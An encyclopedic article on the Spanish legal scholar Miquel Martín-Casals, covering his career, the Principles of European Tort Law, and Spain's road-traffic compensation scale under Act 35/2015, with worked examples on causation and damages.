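# Miquel Martín-Casals: career and work in Spanish and European tort law

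## Education, university posts and the institute in Girona

Miquel Martín-Casals is a Spanish legal scholar who has held a chair of civil law at the University of Girona since 1993. He specializes in tort law, the rules on when a person must compensate another for harm caused outside a contract. Spanish lawyers call it extracontractual civil liability or, more loosely, *derecho de daños* (the law of harms). He is best known for helping to draft the Principles of European Tort Law and Spain's Act 35/2015. The Principles are non-binding model rules that the European Group on Tort Law, a network of scholars, published in 2005, and he sat on the committee that wrote them. Act 35/2015 governs how much compensation victims of road accidents in Spain receive, and he chaired the experts who prepared its first draft. More recently, he has written about who should pay when artificial intelligence causes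 harm.

### What tort lawyers argue about

Suppose a delivery van knocks down a woman on a pedestrian crossing. She hurts her knee, misses two months of work and wants compensation.

Under fault liability, a pedestrian hit by a van has to show that the driver acted intentionally or carelessly, for example by reading a message at the wheel. If the driver was careful and the brakes failed without warning, the pedestrian's claim against the driver fails. Strict liability makes somebody answer for a risk or a defective product whether or not they did anything wrong. The driver could be liable because vans are dangerous to pedestrians, or the manufacturer because the brakes were defective.

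To be compensated, the woman still has to prove causation, meaning that the accident produced the harm she is claiming for. Suppose her knee was already worn, and a surgeon operates on it three months after the accident. Sometimes nobody can tell whether she would have needed the operation if the van had stopped in time. The case then depends on the burden of proof, the rule that decides which party loses if a fact cannot be established. On causation, that is normally the victim. A legislature that finds this too harsh can create a rebuttable presumption, which means the court treats the fact as proved until the other party disproves it.

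Martín-Casals and the legal philosopher Diego Papayannis edited *Uncertain Causation in Tort Law* (2015), a book about cases in which it is uncertain what caused the harm. Suppose doctors put the chance that a van caused a woman's knee damage at 40%, and her losses come to €10,000. A court that asks whether the van more probably than not caused the damage awards her nothing, while a court that divides the loss by probability awards her €4,000. The first approach may deny compensation to a woman whom the van did injure, and the second makes drivers pay part of the losses from injuries they probably did not cause.

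A comparative lawyer takes a case like the van and asks how courts in different countries would decide it, and why they differ, usually by sending a questionnaire to lawyers in each country. Infantino, in *Causation in European Tort Law*, compared sixteen European legal systems using national answers to a single set of factual cases. The cases are described in facts instead of legal terms because two countries can have the same rule on paper and reach opposite results, or have different rules and reach the same result. The work is slow, and in the preface to *The Borderlines of Tort Law*, a comparison of how tort and contract interact, Martín-Casals (2019) thanked the contributors of the national reports for their patience with a project that had gone on for many years.

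### Barcelona, 1978 to 1993

Martín-Casals took his law degree at the University of Barcelona in 1978 and his doctorate there in 1984, with the university's extraordinary prize. The dates come from *Miquel Martin-Casals*, a biography on the website of the American Law Institute, the US body of judges, practitioners and academics that elected him a member. An author note from the Dutch bookseller Jongbloed, also titled *Miquel Martin-Casals*, gives the same dates. It adds that he became assistant professor at the University of Barcelona in 1980 and associate professor at the Autonomous University of Barcelona in 1986, and took the Girona chair in 1993. Neither biography gives the subject of his doctoral thesis.

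Martín-Casals's first post was probably less senior than "assistant professor" suggests. He calls it *professor ajudant*, a junior teaching position, in the speech that opens the Jornades de Dret Català Tossa's *Quaranta anys d'evolució del dret català a les Jornades de Tossa* (2023). The speech is also the best source on his work in those years, which was not mainly on tort law.

Spain has a national Civil Code, but Catalonia and several other regions keep their own civil law, above all on family, inheritance and property. The 1978 Constitution and the Catalan statute of autonomy that followed restored the Catalan parliament's power to legislate on it. Encarna Roca, who would soon be Martín-Casals's head of department, had invited him as a new graduate to a conference on regional civil law in Jaca, in Aragon. Some of the institutions the speakers discussed struck him as venerable relics.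 In the spring of 1980, in the faculty bar, he told colleagues he was surprised that Catalonia had no regular meeting where lawyers could work out what the new legislation should look like. One of them, Ferran Badosa, asked with some irony why he didn't organise one himself, in the seaside town of Tossa de Mar.

Roca, as director, and Martín-Casals, as secretary, organised the conference in a little over four months. About 60 lawyers came that September to discuss *veïnatge civil*, the status that determines which of Spain's civil laws applies to a person. After an edition in Andorra in 1981, the organisers settled on holding it in Tossa at the end of September in even-numbered years, and it has followed the growth of the Catalan Civil Code. Martín-Casals attributed his own part to the recklessness of youth in his speech accepting a prize that the Catalan notaries' college had awarded to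 the conference.

This episode fits what came later, though it would be easy to read too much into it. From the start of his career he worked among notaries, registrars, judges and advocates on what a statute should say as well as what the existing law meant. His publications have kept the same range, and the American Law Institute counts around 180 papers on tort law, contract law, legislative drafting and family law.

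He was also a visiting scholar at the Max Planck Institutes in Frankfurt and Hamburg and at the University of California, Berkeley. The American Law Institute does not give dates for these stays. The Hamburg institute, which specialises in foreign and international private law, is closer to his later work than the Frankfurt institute, which specialises in legal history, and he kept up his connection with Hamburg. In June 2002 the Hamburg institute held a seminar on current developments in European tort law. The online law journal *InDret* published the papers the following April, and Martín-Casals (2003) presented them in *Introduction to this special issue*.

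Most of the evidence suggests that Martín-Casals is still in post at Girona. He signed a 2023 article on the Principles of European Tort Law as Professor of Civil Law there, and a doctoral student of his completed a thesis in 2025. The *Research groups* page of the University of Girona's private law department lists him as principal researcher of its European private law group. None of these sources describes him as emeritus. However, the department's page is undated, and he says in the Tossa speech that he was 22 at the time of the Jaca conference, which makes him about 70 now, the age at which professors at Spanish public universities must retire. It is quite possible that his status has changed in the past year or so.

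### The Institute of European and Comparative Private Law

The Girona institute is a research centre inside the university, and Martín-Casals is its former director. The exact date he stepped down is unclear. He probably held the post until at least 2015, because a speaker's biography that mentions an honour from that year still lists him as director. The biography comes from the *XI Conversatorio Nacional de la Jurisdicción civil, familia, agraria y ambiental* of Colombia's supreme court, the Corte Suprema de Justicia. His colleague Jordi Ribot directed the institute from 2019 to 2023, according to the *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) on the website of AQU Catalunya, the Catalan agency for university quality, so the handover came in 2019 or shortly before.

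The institute took over the Tossa conferences and publishes their proceedings. The University of Girona's list includes volumes on property law (2007), inheritance (2009), contracts and tort (2011), and digital transformation and sustainability (2025). The institute also runs meetings on tort law. In 2009 it held a one-day meeting with the civil chamber of the Spanish Supreme Court. In June 2024 it hosted a two-day symposium on tort law reform in Europe and beyond, subtitled "Why is Tort Law Reform So Difficult?" In May 2026 it held a meeting on whether Spain needs a statute on medical liability. It also works with the tort law institutes in Vienna, whose staff helped produce *The Borderlines of Tort Law*.

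Its main teaching programme is a master's degree in tort law, which Martín-Casals also directed for a time. Ribot helped design the degree and coordinated it from 2012 to 2015. The University of Girona's brochure for 2024–25, *Máster en Derecho de Daños* (2024), describes a 60-credit course for at most 30 students, with 42 of the credits taught in fourteen intensive weeks between January and April. The teaching is in Spanish, and the university arranges the calendar to suit students from Latin America.

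The course contains an unusual amount of philosophy. The compulsory subjects include those a practitioner would expect, such as traffic accidents, defective products, medical liability, insurance and the liability of public authorities. They also include the economic analysis of tort law and a course on the theory of knowledge behind proof in liability cases. Students can then specialise either in the private law of liability or in the foundations of private law, where the options include philosophical accounts of causation and the use of expert evidence. In the van accident example, a student learns both what the woman can claim for her knee and what it means to say that the van "caused" the damage.

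In its brochure, the university advertises the programme as the only official master's degree in tort law. Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, in a survey of comparable courses, described it as one of the first postgraduate degrees in the field in Spain. Its current accreditation runs until September 2027, according to EQAR's *Programme in Tort Law* (2021), an entry in the European register of quality agencies.

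### Doctoral students

The University of Girona's *Read theses* lists twelve doctorates completed at the institute between 1996 and 2025. Martín-Casals supervised eleven of them, eight alone and three with Yves Picod of the University of Perpignan, under an arrangement that gives the student both a French and a Spanish doctorate.

Nearly all of the eleven are about liability, and several deal directly with a basic concept. Maria Lubomira Kubica wrote on risk and strict liability (2015), Mònica Casadellà on when an employer is liable for the acts of people working under its direction (2014), and Álex Zúñiga on gross fault (2025). Others are related to his work on road accidents. Jaime Solis studied the reasoned offers that Spanish motor insurers have to make to victims (2023), and Luis Alejandro Holguín compared how the main European systems compensate for a death, in order to propose a model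 for Colombia (2022).

Some of the students stayed at the institute and now do much of its research. Albert Ruda, whose 2006 thesis dealt with purely ecological damage, supervised the only thesis on the list that Martín-Casals did not. Josep Solé wrote the earliest thesis on the list, in 1996, on what makes a product defective. In 2025 he published an article on the same question under the new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853.

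Two further projects concern machines. The University of Girona's *Theses in progress* lists José Carlos Hernández Zuluaga as working under Martín-Casals on the Principles of European Tort Law and harm by autonomous digital agents. Clara Bonfils Gispert is writing on the foundations of liability in robotics and artificial intelligence, with Martín-Casals and Picod as joint supervisors. The difficulty in both is deciding whose carelessness the injured woman must prove if software was driving the van and no person was steering it from moment to moment.

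It is hard to tell how far the two AI theses have progressed. Neither is listed as completed. The page still shows Zúñiga's thesis as unfinished, although the university's other list records it as completed in 2025, so the page's entries are at least a year old.

### Memberships and honours

Martín-Casals is an elected member of the American Law Institute, which has few European academics among its members. The institute is best known for its Restatements, which set out American case law as numbered rules. Courts do not have to follow them but often do. He helped to draft similar non-binding principles for Europe. The International Academy of Comparative Law, based in The Hague, elected him in 2011. He has belonged to the European Group on Tort Law since 1998, and also to GRERCA, a French-speaking group of researchers involved in reforming French and Belgian tort law. He advises the European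 Centre of Tort and Insurance Law in Vienna and sits on the academic committee of the Institute for European Traffic Law.

The website of Climate Principles for Enterprises, a project on companies' legal obligations over climate change, carries a biography of Martín-Casals. It covers his chair, his memberships and his work on road accidents, but not what he did for the project. He may have helped to draft the principles, commented on them, or simply lent his support.

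The honours came almost all at once, in 2015, the year in which Act 35/2015 passed. The American Law Institute lists three personal awards:

- European Lawyer of the Year in the area of personal injury, from PEOPIL, the association of Pan-European Personal Injury Lawyers
- the Magistrate Ruiz Vadillo Award, from the Spanish association of lawyers who specialise in liability and insurance
- the Cross of Honour of the Order of San Raimundo de Peñafort, a Spanish decoration for which the Ministry of Justice put him forward.

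The biography gives no separate reasons for the honours beyond recognition of his work. The University of Girona's short notice, *Dr Miquel Martin Casals Jurist of the Year 2015*, attributes that title to his contributions to European tort law and his leadership of the commission that drafted the new law on traffic injuries. The notice doesn't name the body that awarded the title. It may well be a loose translation of the PEOPIL award, in which case it is not a fourth honour. The commission also received a prize from the Inade Foundation for its draft of the law.

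## The European Group on Tort Law and its Principles

Jaap Spier, then professor of private law at Tilburg in the Netherlands, founded the European Group on Tort Law in 1992. By 2005 it had twenty members, most of them from the fifteen countries that made up the EU before 2004, with others from Switzerland, the Czech Republic, Israel, South Africa and the United States. Some of the members from outside the fifteen had first-hand knowledge of reforms at home. The Swiss member, Pierre Widmer, had chaired the commission on reforming his country's liability law, and Gary Schwartz was helping to draft the new American Restatement on tort while he was a member. After Schwartz died in 2001, Michael Green, another of the Restatement's drafters, took his place.

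Martín-Casals has been a member of the Group since 1998 and sat on its Drafting Committee from 2003 to 2005, according to the American Law Institute. According to his biography at Climate Principles for Enterprises, he has coordinated the Group with Bernhard A. Koch of Innsbruck since 2009.

### From questionnaire to article

Shortly before the Group presented its Principles in Vienna in May 2005, Martín-Casals explained how it had produced them in *Una primera aproximación a los Principios de Derecho europeo* (2005). The Group took one topic at a time, such as fault or causation, and put one or more "comparative reporters" in charge of it. They wrote a questionnaire that combined direct questions about the law with short hypothetical cases covering much the same ground. The cases served as a check on the answers to the direct questions. If a national expert stated a rule but then decided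 a case against it, something was wrong with the stated rule.

Writing the questions was hard because a problem that is important in one country may barely exist in another. One example is whether a victim in a coma should receive the same compensation as a conscious victim for non-pecuniary loss, which is harm with no market price, such as pain or bereavement.

The other members commented on the questionnaire, and national experts then answered it in written reports. The reporter compared the answers in a preliminary paper, and the whole Group met to check that the paper described each country's law correctly. Once the comparison was finished, the reporter sent proposed articles to the nine-member Drafting Committee. The committee settled the text and added an introduction, a commentary and, for the harder rules, short worked examples. Members signed their own parts of the commentary and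 recorded where the Group had disagreed. Because the commentary also carried some weight as guidance, they argued at length about whether a point belonged in the article or in the commentary.

The Group published its preparatory studies as it went along. The eighth of the ten volumes in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Unification of Tort Law Series* is *Contributory Negligence* (2004), which Martín-Casals edited with Ulrich Magnus of Hamburg. He then wrote the commentary on chapter 8 of the Principles, which covers the same subject. He and Magnus probably also wrote the first draft of the chapter's single article, since reporters proposed the first drafts, but nine people settled the wording, so the article should not be called his. He also translated the Principles into Spanish and, with Albert Ruda, into Catalan.

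### How the Principles decide a claim

The European Group on Tort Law's *Principles of European Tort Law* (2005) contain 36 articles. The first digit of an article's number is its chapter number, so article 3:103 is in chapter 3, on causation. The case of the woman knocked down by a delivery van on a pedestrian crossing shows how the articles fit together.

The "basic norm" in article 1:101 rests on the old idea that people bear their own losses unless the law has a reason to pass them to someone else. The article names three reasons in particular: the defendant's fault, the defendant's abnormally dangerous activity, and harm caused by an auxiliary, such as an employee, in the course of the job. Liability also requires damage to a legally protected interest and a causal link.

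Under article 2:102 of the Principles, life, bodily and mental integrity, human dignity and liberty have the most extensive protection. Property also has extensive protection, while purely economic interests may have less. The woman's knee is therefore at the top of the ranking. A café that loses a day's takings because the police close the street is near the bottom, since it has lost money without any injury to its owner or its property. The ranking only guides the judge. German law starts from a list of protected interests and English law from a list of separate wrongs, while French and Spanish law have a general clause on fault and leave the detail to the courts. The Principles are closer to the French and Spanish model. The gap may be smaller in practice, since, as Koch (2003) pointed out, German law has gone beyond its statutory limits to protect personality rights.

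Article 3:101 applies the usual test for causation, under which an activity is a cause if the damage would not have happened without it. On its own, this test would make liability too broad. If a careless van driver injures a woman and lightning strikes her ambulance on the way to hospital, his carelessness is a cause of her burns too. Article 3:201 therefore allows a court to limit liability based on factors such as how foreseeable the damage was, the ordinary risks of life, and the purpose of the rule that the driver broke. The test can also fail to identify a cause. If two vans hit the woman at the same moment and either alone would have done all the damage, each driver could argue that she would have suffered the same damage without him. Article 3:102 treats both as causes.

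Fault means falling short of what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. Article 4:102 lists factors to consider, including the danger of the activity, the expertise expected of the person and the cost of precautions. A court may relax the standard for age, disability or "extraordinary circumstances". The Group's disputed example of such circumstances was a junior doctor who stops at a road accident after more than 60 hours on duty and makes the injuries worse.

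Martín-Casals openly disagreed with some of his colleagues about how to judge whether a child was at fault. He thought courts should compare the child with others of the same age, as most European countries do. He read the commentary as relying instead on the particular child's mental development, which might leave parents having to prove in court that their child was less intelligent than other children. He blamed the commentary's approach on the stubbornness of members who had already lost the argument for a subjective idea of fault.

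Normally, the woman has to prove the driver's fault. Under article 4:201, a court may reverse the burden of proof depending on how serious the danger was. Under article 4:202, a business that uses staff or technical equipment has to show that it took proper care if a defect in its operations causes harm. If the brakes failed because something went wrong in the company's depot, the woman would not need to find out which mechanic did what. The drafters saw fault and strict liability as two ends of a continuum, with these reversals in between.

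Article 5:101 imposes strict liability on two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes all due care, and it must not be in common usage. Driving fails the second condition because it is so common. Someone injured by a careful driver therefore has no claim under this article, and under article 5:102 depends on strict liability in national law, or on an analogy with it where national law permits one. Martín-Casals called this one of the worst-resolved parts of the Principles. England treated even road accidents as a matter of fault, while French courts kept extending strict liability, and the Group could not agree on a list of risks. After what he described as very hard debates, members who wanted to leave the matter largely to national legislatures defeated those who wanted a flexible general clause.

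Under article 6:102, the delivery company is liable for damage caused by a driver who broke the required standard of conduct, however carefully it chose and supervised him. This rule does not cover independent contractors, so a passenger is not normally liable for a taxi driver's carelessness.

Suppose, though, that the woman stepped out while looking at her phone. Article 8:101, the subject of Martín-Casals's commentary, allows the court to reduce or exclude liability as far as it considers just. The court considers the woman's own fault and anything else that would count if she were the defendant. A claimant whose own dangerous activity contributed to the harm can therefore lose part of the damages without having been careless, which is why the article's title refers to "contributory conduct or activity". Jansen (2012), in *Contributory Negligence (Contributory Conduct or Activity)*, also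 considered the traditional term, "contributory negligence", misleading. Martín-Casals's objection was more practical. In English usage the term meant a reduction, but in American usage it recalled an older rule under which the victim lost everything. If the woman had died, her conduct would reduce her family's claim in the same way.

If two careless drivers are both responsible for the same injury, their liability is solidary under article 9:101, so the injured person may claim the whole sum from either of them. The driver who pays can recover a fair share from the other under article 9:102. If the other is bankrupt, the driver who paid bears the loss.

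### Two possible causes of a €100,000 loss

Suppose two factories carelessly release solvent into a river on the same night, and a fish farm downstream loses stock worth €100,000. Either release would have been enough to kill the fish, but only one did, and nobody can tell which. The evidence suggests a 70% likelihood that it was factory A's and a 30% likelihood that it was factory B's.

Under article 3:103, each factory's release counts as a cause to the extent of its likelihood, so A pays €70,000 and B pays €30,000. Martín-Casals presented this as a middle course between Austrian and German law, which hold both solidarily liable, and Swiss law, which generally holds neither liable. A court could instead follow an all-or-nothing rule and ask only which factory more probably than not killed the fish.

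| Rule | Factory A pays | Factory B pays | Fish farm receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share by likelihood (article 3:103) | €70,000 | €30,000 | €100,000 |
| More probable than not | €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 |
| Solidary liability | up to €100,000 | up to €100,000 | €100,000 |
| No liability without proof of the actual cause | €0 | €0 | €0 |

Sharing liability is easiest to justify when the same thing happens many times. In a hundred such nights, A would kill the fish about 70 times and B about 30 times. Under article 3:103, A would pay €7 million and B €3 million, which is about the harm that each did. Under the more-probable-than-not rule, A would pay €10 million, and B would have no financial reason to be careful. On any single night, however, sharing makes one factory pay for harm it did not cause. The fish farm also bears the risk that a factory goes bankrupt. If A cannot pay, the farm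 receives only €30,000, whereas under solidary liability it could collect the full sum from B.

Article 3:106 applies the same reasoning when one possible cause lies with the victim, such as the existing wear in the woman's knee. She then bears the matching share of the loss herself. How the loss is divided depends on the percentage given to each possible cause, and courts will often have little to base it on. A judge who puts factory A at 60% instead of 70% moves €10,000 of liability to the other defendant, perhaps on no more than an impression.

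### Later comparisons

Martín-Casals took up uncertain causation again in the 2015 book he edited with Diego Papayannis. His other comparative volumes deal with areas that the Principles cover briefly or not at all. *Children in Tort Law*, in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Tort and Insurance Law Series*, has one part on children who cause harm (2006) and another on children as victims.

When he wrote about the Principles, Martín-Casals had already found that national laws on children differ a great deal. In Germany a child under seven could not be at fault, and in some cases the limit was ten. The Dutch limit was fourteen, and Spain had no fixed age. Parents' liability varied just as much. Dutch parents were strictly liable for children under fourteen. For children of fourteen and fifteen the law presumed the parents' fault, and from sixteen the victim had to prove it. Martín-Casals thought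 the Dutch rules more realistic than Spanish law, which in theory let parents escape liability by proving that they had supervised properly, though in practice the courts did not accept such proof. Article 6:101 of the Principles also lets parents escape liability in this way, with no distinction by age, so it could have the same problem.

*The Borderlines of Tort Law* (2019) came from a project that Martín-Casals led for the Group from 2016. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences, the contributors compared the basis of liability, the amount of compensation, defences and time limits in tort and contract claims. They also examined whether a person who has both claims can choose between them. A passenger injured on a bus, for example, has a contract with the bus company and may also have a claim in tort. The choice can decide the case, because under the Spanish Civil Code a tort claim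 normally expires after one year and a contract claim after five.

### Courts and legislatures

The Principles have been used most in Spain. Between 2007 and February 2023, the civil chamber of the Spanish Supreme Court quoted them in at least 20 judgments, and the provincial courts of appeal did so in at least 320. The most influential judgment, from July 2007, concerned a woman who went to dinner with close friends, walked ahead alone down a corridor with the lights off, stepped on a small toy with wheels and fell. The Supreme Court decided that her hosts were not at fault. It emphasised one of the factors in article 4:102, the "relationship of proximity or special reliance" between the parties, and reasoned that such a familiar guest could not expect extreme care. It added that the article's criteria could supplement the brief fault clause in the Spanish Civil Code.

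In 2019, the Supreme Court decided a case about a 2011 traffic accident. The compensation scale in force at the time had no provision for replacing prostheses in the future. The court relied on its general case law and on article 10:202 of the Principles, which covers reasonable expenses, and ordered the insurer to pay €459,000.

Courts elsewhere have used the Principles less. The Portuguese Supreme Court cited them in 2009 and remarked that Portugal had somewhat ignored them, which seems to have remained true. Polish and Czech judges have cited article 10:301 when awarding compensation to relatives of people with very serious injuries. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights awarded about €1.87 billion to shareholders of Yukos, the Russian oil company. Two dissenting judges used the articles on causation against the award, arguing that the company would have gone into liquidation anyway.

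The Principles' influence on legislation is harder to establish, because drafters often do not name their sources and similar rules may have a common origin. An Austrian reform draft of 2005 closely resembles the Principles, but Helmut Koziol was a leading figure in both projects. Similarly, the Spanish Supreme Court has recognised the Principles' influence on Spain's Act 35/2015, but Martín-Casals chaired the experts who drafted it.

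Belgium provides better evidence of the Principles' influence. A bill for a new Book 6 of the Civil Code reached parliament in March 2023 with a long commentary. Its drafters considered solidary liability for alternative causes but chose to divide liability by likelihood, and they reproduced article 3:103 in full. They also named article 2:103 as the direct source of another rule. Book 6 has been in force since 1 January 2025, according to *The new Product Liability Directive*, a note by the law firm ALTIUS.

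### The argument over harmonisation

Spanish courts had already applied the Principles when a 2009 report to the French Senate dismissed them as a scholarly contribution that nobody had applied anywhere. The report was right that no legislature had asked for the Principles and that no court has to follow them. In *Principles of European Tort Law*, the edition with the commentary, Busnelli, Comandé and colleagues offered them only as a proposal for discussion and a possible guide for national legislatures.

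A more serious problem is how much the Principles leave to the judge. Under article 3:201 liability depends on "factors such as" the five listed, and under article 8:101 a court may reduce it by whatever amount seems just. Two courts could apply the same words and reach opposite results, which would undermine harmonisation. Martín-Casals (2017), in *The 'Principles of European Tort Law' (PETL)*, defended this as a "flexible system" that avoids excessive vagueness. The idea is that a judge who must work through named factors has less freedom than one given only the word "fault". The toy case gives this defence little support, because Spanish commentators doubted that the Supreme Court had understood "proximity" as the Group meant it, and the court used it to lower the standard of care.

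Flexibility is easier to defend in article 10:401, which allows a court in exceptional cases to reduce damages that would crush the defendant. This was one of the articles the Group argued over most. The deciding factor was the finding that courts in most European countries already made such reductions, openly or not. Under a rule, even a vague one, they at least have to give reasons for the reduction.

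Whether Europe needs a common tort law is a separate question. Louis Visscher of Erasmus University Rotterdam and a co-author asked in the subtitle of their own *The Principles of European Tort Law* whether the Group's text was the right path to harmonisation. Uniform rules might save a manufacturer that sells in many countries some legal fees, but a van accident in Girona seldom concerns anyone outside Spain. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Principles of European Tort Law*, the Group's members believe that advancing European tort law matters greatly to citizens and the economy, but that belief does not really answer the question. Martín-Casals's 2017 account is more modest and easier to defend. He wrote that the drafters looked for principles that European laws already share, and proposed better solutions where they found none or thought the shared ones unsatisfactory. A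 national legislature can borrow a good rule on uncertain causation, as Belgium did, without wanting the rest of Europe to adopt it.

On the evidence so far, the Principles have done little to harmonise the decisions of national courts. Askeland (2026), in *Court Practice and Harmonisation*, reviewed 25 years of cases in the European Tort Law Yearbooks and found that the Principles had had a relatively modest influence on the supreme courts, unlike EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The Spanish figures are compatible with this finding, since Spain accounts for so much of the Principles' use.

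Martín-Casals has wondered in print whether the Group is a zombie, left over from the harmonisation projects that began in the 1980s. He concluded that it should continue and produce a second version of the Principles. The abstract of his 2017 article calls the Principles "expanded and updated", but this probably refers to the Group's further studies, because the article itself presents an improved version as future work and lawyers still use the 2005 text.

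Strict liability is the most urgent part of the revision. In *The Principles of European Tort Law*, a special journal issue on gaps in the Principles edited by Chappuis, Forster and Kadner Graziano (2024), Christoph Oertel called strict liability the Principles' "black hole and central building site". Contributors to the two-part project wanted a robust strict liability rule for road traffic, which would give the woman on the crossing the claim that article 5:101 denies her. The Group began drafting new provisions on strict liability in 2023 and planned to show them to outside experts. It does not appear to have published a revised text yet. In its conference programme for April 2026, the Institute for European Tort Law (2026) still described drafting the Principles as the Group's core project.

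## The Spanish scale for road traffic injuries

Spanish law already gives the woman on the crossing the claim she lacks under the Principles. Under the consolidated motor liability act (BOE 2004), a driver who injures someone is liable, even if he drove carefully, because driving creates a risk. He avoids liability only by proving that the accident was entirely the victim's fault or the result of force majeure, which does not include brake failure. If the woman was partly to blame, for example because she was looking at her phone, the court reduces her compensation by up to 75%. It normally makes no reduction for an injured pedestrian under fourteen.

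The same act also sets the amount of compensation, using tables that Spanish lawyers call the *baremo* (scale). The tables apply even if the driver had no insurance.

### Why Spain uses tables

Without a table, a judge has to pick a figure for non-pecuniary loss. Two judges can pick very different figures for the same injury, and nobody can show that either is wrong. With a table, people with the same injury receive similar sums, victims can check an insurer's offer without going to court, and insurers can predict what claims will cost.

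Spain's legislature introduced a binding scale in 1995. For a permanent injury, one table gave the medical points and another converted them into money. The value of each point fell with the victim's age and rose with the total number of points. "Correction factors" then raised or lowered the result by a percentage to allow for other circumstances, including lost income.

The scale's weakness was its correction factors, which did not depend on the victim's actual loss of income. A 10% supplement on a €20,000 injury was €2,000, whether the victim lost a month's wages or a career. In 2000 the Constitutional Court struck down the factors for temporary incapacity in cases where the driver's fault had caused the accident, but they still applied to accidents without fault.

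The government's 2015 bill, published in the parliamentary gazette BOCG, was meant to put victims as nearly as possible in the position they would have been in without the accident. It added claimants and types of loss that the old scale had left out, and set separate rules for financial loss. Martinez, whose 2009–10 master's thesis was written with help from the insurers' association UNESPA, thought that almost fifteen years of use had amply demonstrated the old scale's merits.

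### Drafting Act 35/2015

Biographies of Martín-Casals date the committee of experts to 2010 and his appointment as its chair to 2011. The ministries may have assembled the committee before naming a chair, but the sequence is uncertain.

The committee prepared the draft articles. The Instituto de Actuarios Españoles' *Bases técnicas actuariales del sistema para la valoración de los daños*, dated 6 June 2014, contains the separate actuarial method needed to calculate what a family loses when an earner dies. It refers to the articles of the reform, so a draft must have existed by then.

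The bill reached parliament in April 2015. In May the small centrist party UPyD proposed amendments, the first of which was to the rule on the victim's own fault (BOCG, 2015). On 7 September a Senate committee approved the lower house's text unchanged (BOCG, *Proyecto de Ley de reforma del Sistema para la valoración*, 2015). The Act became law that month and came into force on 1 January 2016.

One likely reason for the speed is that the main parties had already settled their differences. The government said the new scale had broad consensus, and *La reforma consensuada del sistema legal de valoración de daños personales* (2015), an article in the insurance journal *Consorseguros*, described it the same way. Martín-Casals deserves credit for leading the drafting, but not for particular rules, because the committee worked as a group, actuaries devised the lost-earnings method, and ministers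 and parliament made the final decisions.

### From an injury to a sum

The scale has one group of tables for deaths, one for permanent after-effects (*secuelas*) and one for temporary injuries. Each group deals separately with the harm that everyone in that position suffers, the harm particular to the claimant, and financial loss.

| | Basic personal harm (A) | Particular personal harm (B) | Financial loss (C) |
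|---|---|---|---|
| Death (table 1) | A fixed sum for each bereaved person | For example, having lived with the victim | Expenses, funeral, lost support |
| After-effects (table 2) | Medical points and age | For example, loss of quality of life | Future treatment, care, lost earnings |
| Temporary injury (table 3) | A sum for each day | Worse days, surgical operations | Treatment, other expenses, lost earnings |

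*El baremo de tráfico*, written by Ataz for law students at Murcia, lists five groups who can claim compensation after a death: the spouse, parents and grandparents, children and grandchildren, siblings, and others who were close to the victim. Each person has a separate claim, so a large family receives more in total than a small one.

Suppose the woman on the crossing survives with a damaged knee. Her claim has two stages. The first covers her temporary injury and lasts until doctors decide that her condition has stabilised. Under Table 3, she receives a daily sum, which is higher for days when the injury kept her from ordinary activities, and a further sum for the operation. This stage also includes her two months of lost pay.

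Whatever is still wrong with the knee after that date is an after-effect. A doctor looks up the condition in table 2.A.1 and chooses a number of points within the range it allows. If there are several after-effects, a formula combines their points. Table 2.A.2 then gives the basic sum for that number of points and the victim's age. The sum falls with age because an older person can expect to live with the damage for less time. In the 2024 version from Fundación MAPFRE, a single point was worth €1,111.94 for the youngest children, and about €3.40 less for each additional year at the youngest ages.

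Lost earnings are the hardest part to calculate. The calculation multiplies the income the victim loses in a year, which the Act calls the multiplicand, by a coefficient called the multiplier, which reflects how long the loss will last, among other things. The actuarial method in force, in BOE (2022), also accounts for what a widowed spouse gains financially from the death. Families do not have to do the arithmetic, since the tables list the results by income, age and length of marriage.

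### A death in 2026

Suppose instead that the van kills a woman of 35. She was single and lived with both her parents. Her only brother, aged 33, lives elsewhere. Nobody depended on her income, so there is no claim for lost support. The funeral cost €4,000.

The sums come from the tables in BOE's *Ley 5/2025, de 24 de julio* (2025), increased by 2.9% for 2026 under BOE's *Resolución de 3 de febrero de 2026* (2026) and rounded to the nearest euro.

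| Table | Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Parents of a child over 30 | 2 × €52,276 | €104,553 |
| 1.B | Parents who lived with her | 2 × €39,207 | €78,415 |
| 1.A | Brother over 30 | 1 × €19,604 | €19,604 |
| 1.B | Only claimant in his group | 25% of €19,604 | €4,901 |
| 1.C | Expenses without receipts | 3 × €523 | €1,568 |
| 1.C | Funeral | Actual cost | €4,000 |
| | **Total** | | **€213,041** |

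Each parent receives about €92,000, including the small allowance for expenses, and the brother receives about €25,000. If the woman had been a quarter to blame for the accident, every item, including funeral costs, would fall by a quarter, and the total would be about €159,780.

The basic sum for a parent drops from €91,484 to €52,276 once the child is over 30, apparently because grown children are assumed to have moved out. The supplement for living with their daughter exactly restores the difference, so these parents receive what they would have received if she had been 25. Parents whose 35-year-old daughter had left home would receive much less.

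If the woman had been married and had looked after the home full time, her husband could also claim for the loss of that work. For a marriage of up to fifteen years, the lowest row of the 2025 table gives a husband in his forties about €128,900, before any later adjustment. In some situations claimants can ask for more than the tables give. They then need an individual actuarial valuation that uses the official method (Instituto de Actuarios Españoles, 2026).

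### Can a table compensate in full?

The Act aims at full compensation, but a fixed sum for grief can't match each person's loss exactly. The brother in the example receives the same €25,000 whether he spoke to his sister every day or had not seen her for ten years. Table 1.B lets judges add up to 25% for "exceptional" harm, which helps a brother who was unusually close but doesn't prevent overpayment to one who was distant.

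This objection is weaker than it looks, because a judge without a table would not know the right figure either. Hearing evidence on how much a claimant loved his sister would be slow and unpleasant, and would probably favour whoever told the best story. Lost wages can be calculated exactly, or nearly so, and a crude table therefore does more damage there. For this reason, separating financial loss from personal harm was probably the most important change in the 2015 reform.

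Victims and insurers disagree about how high the amounts should be, but both have reasons to prefer a scale to open-ended litigation. The victims' association Stop Accidentes prepared slides on the new tables that set out what bereaved families could claim, starting with €90,000 for a widowed spouse. The equivalent sum in 2026 is about €117,600.

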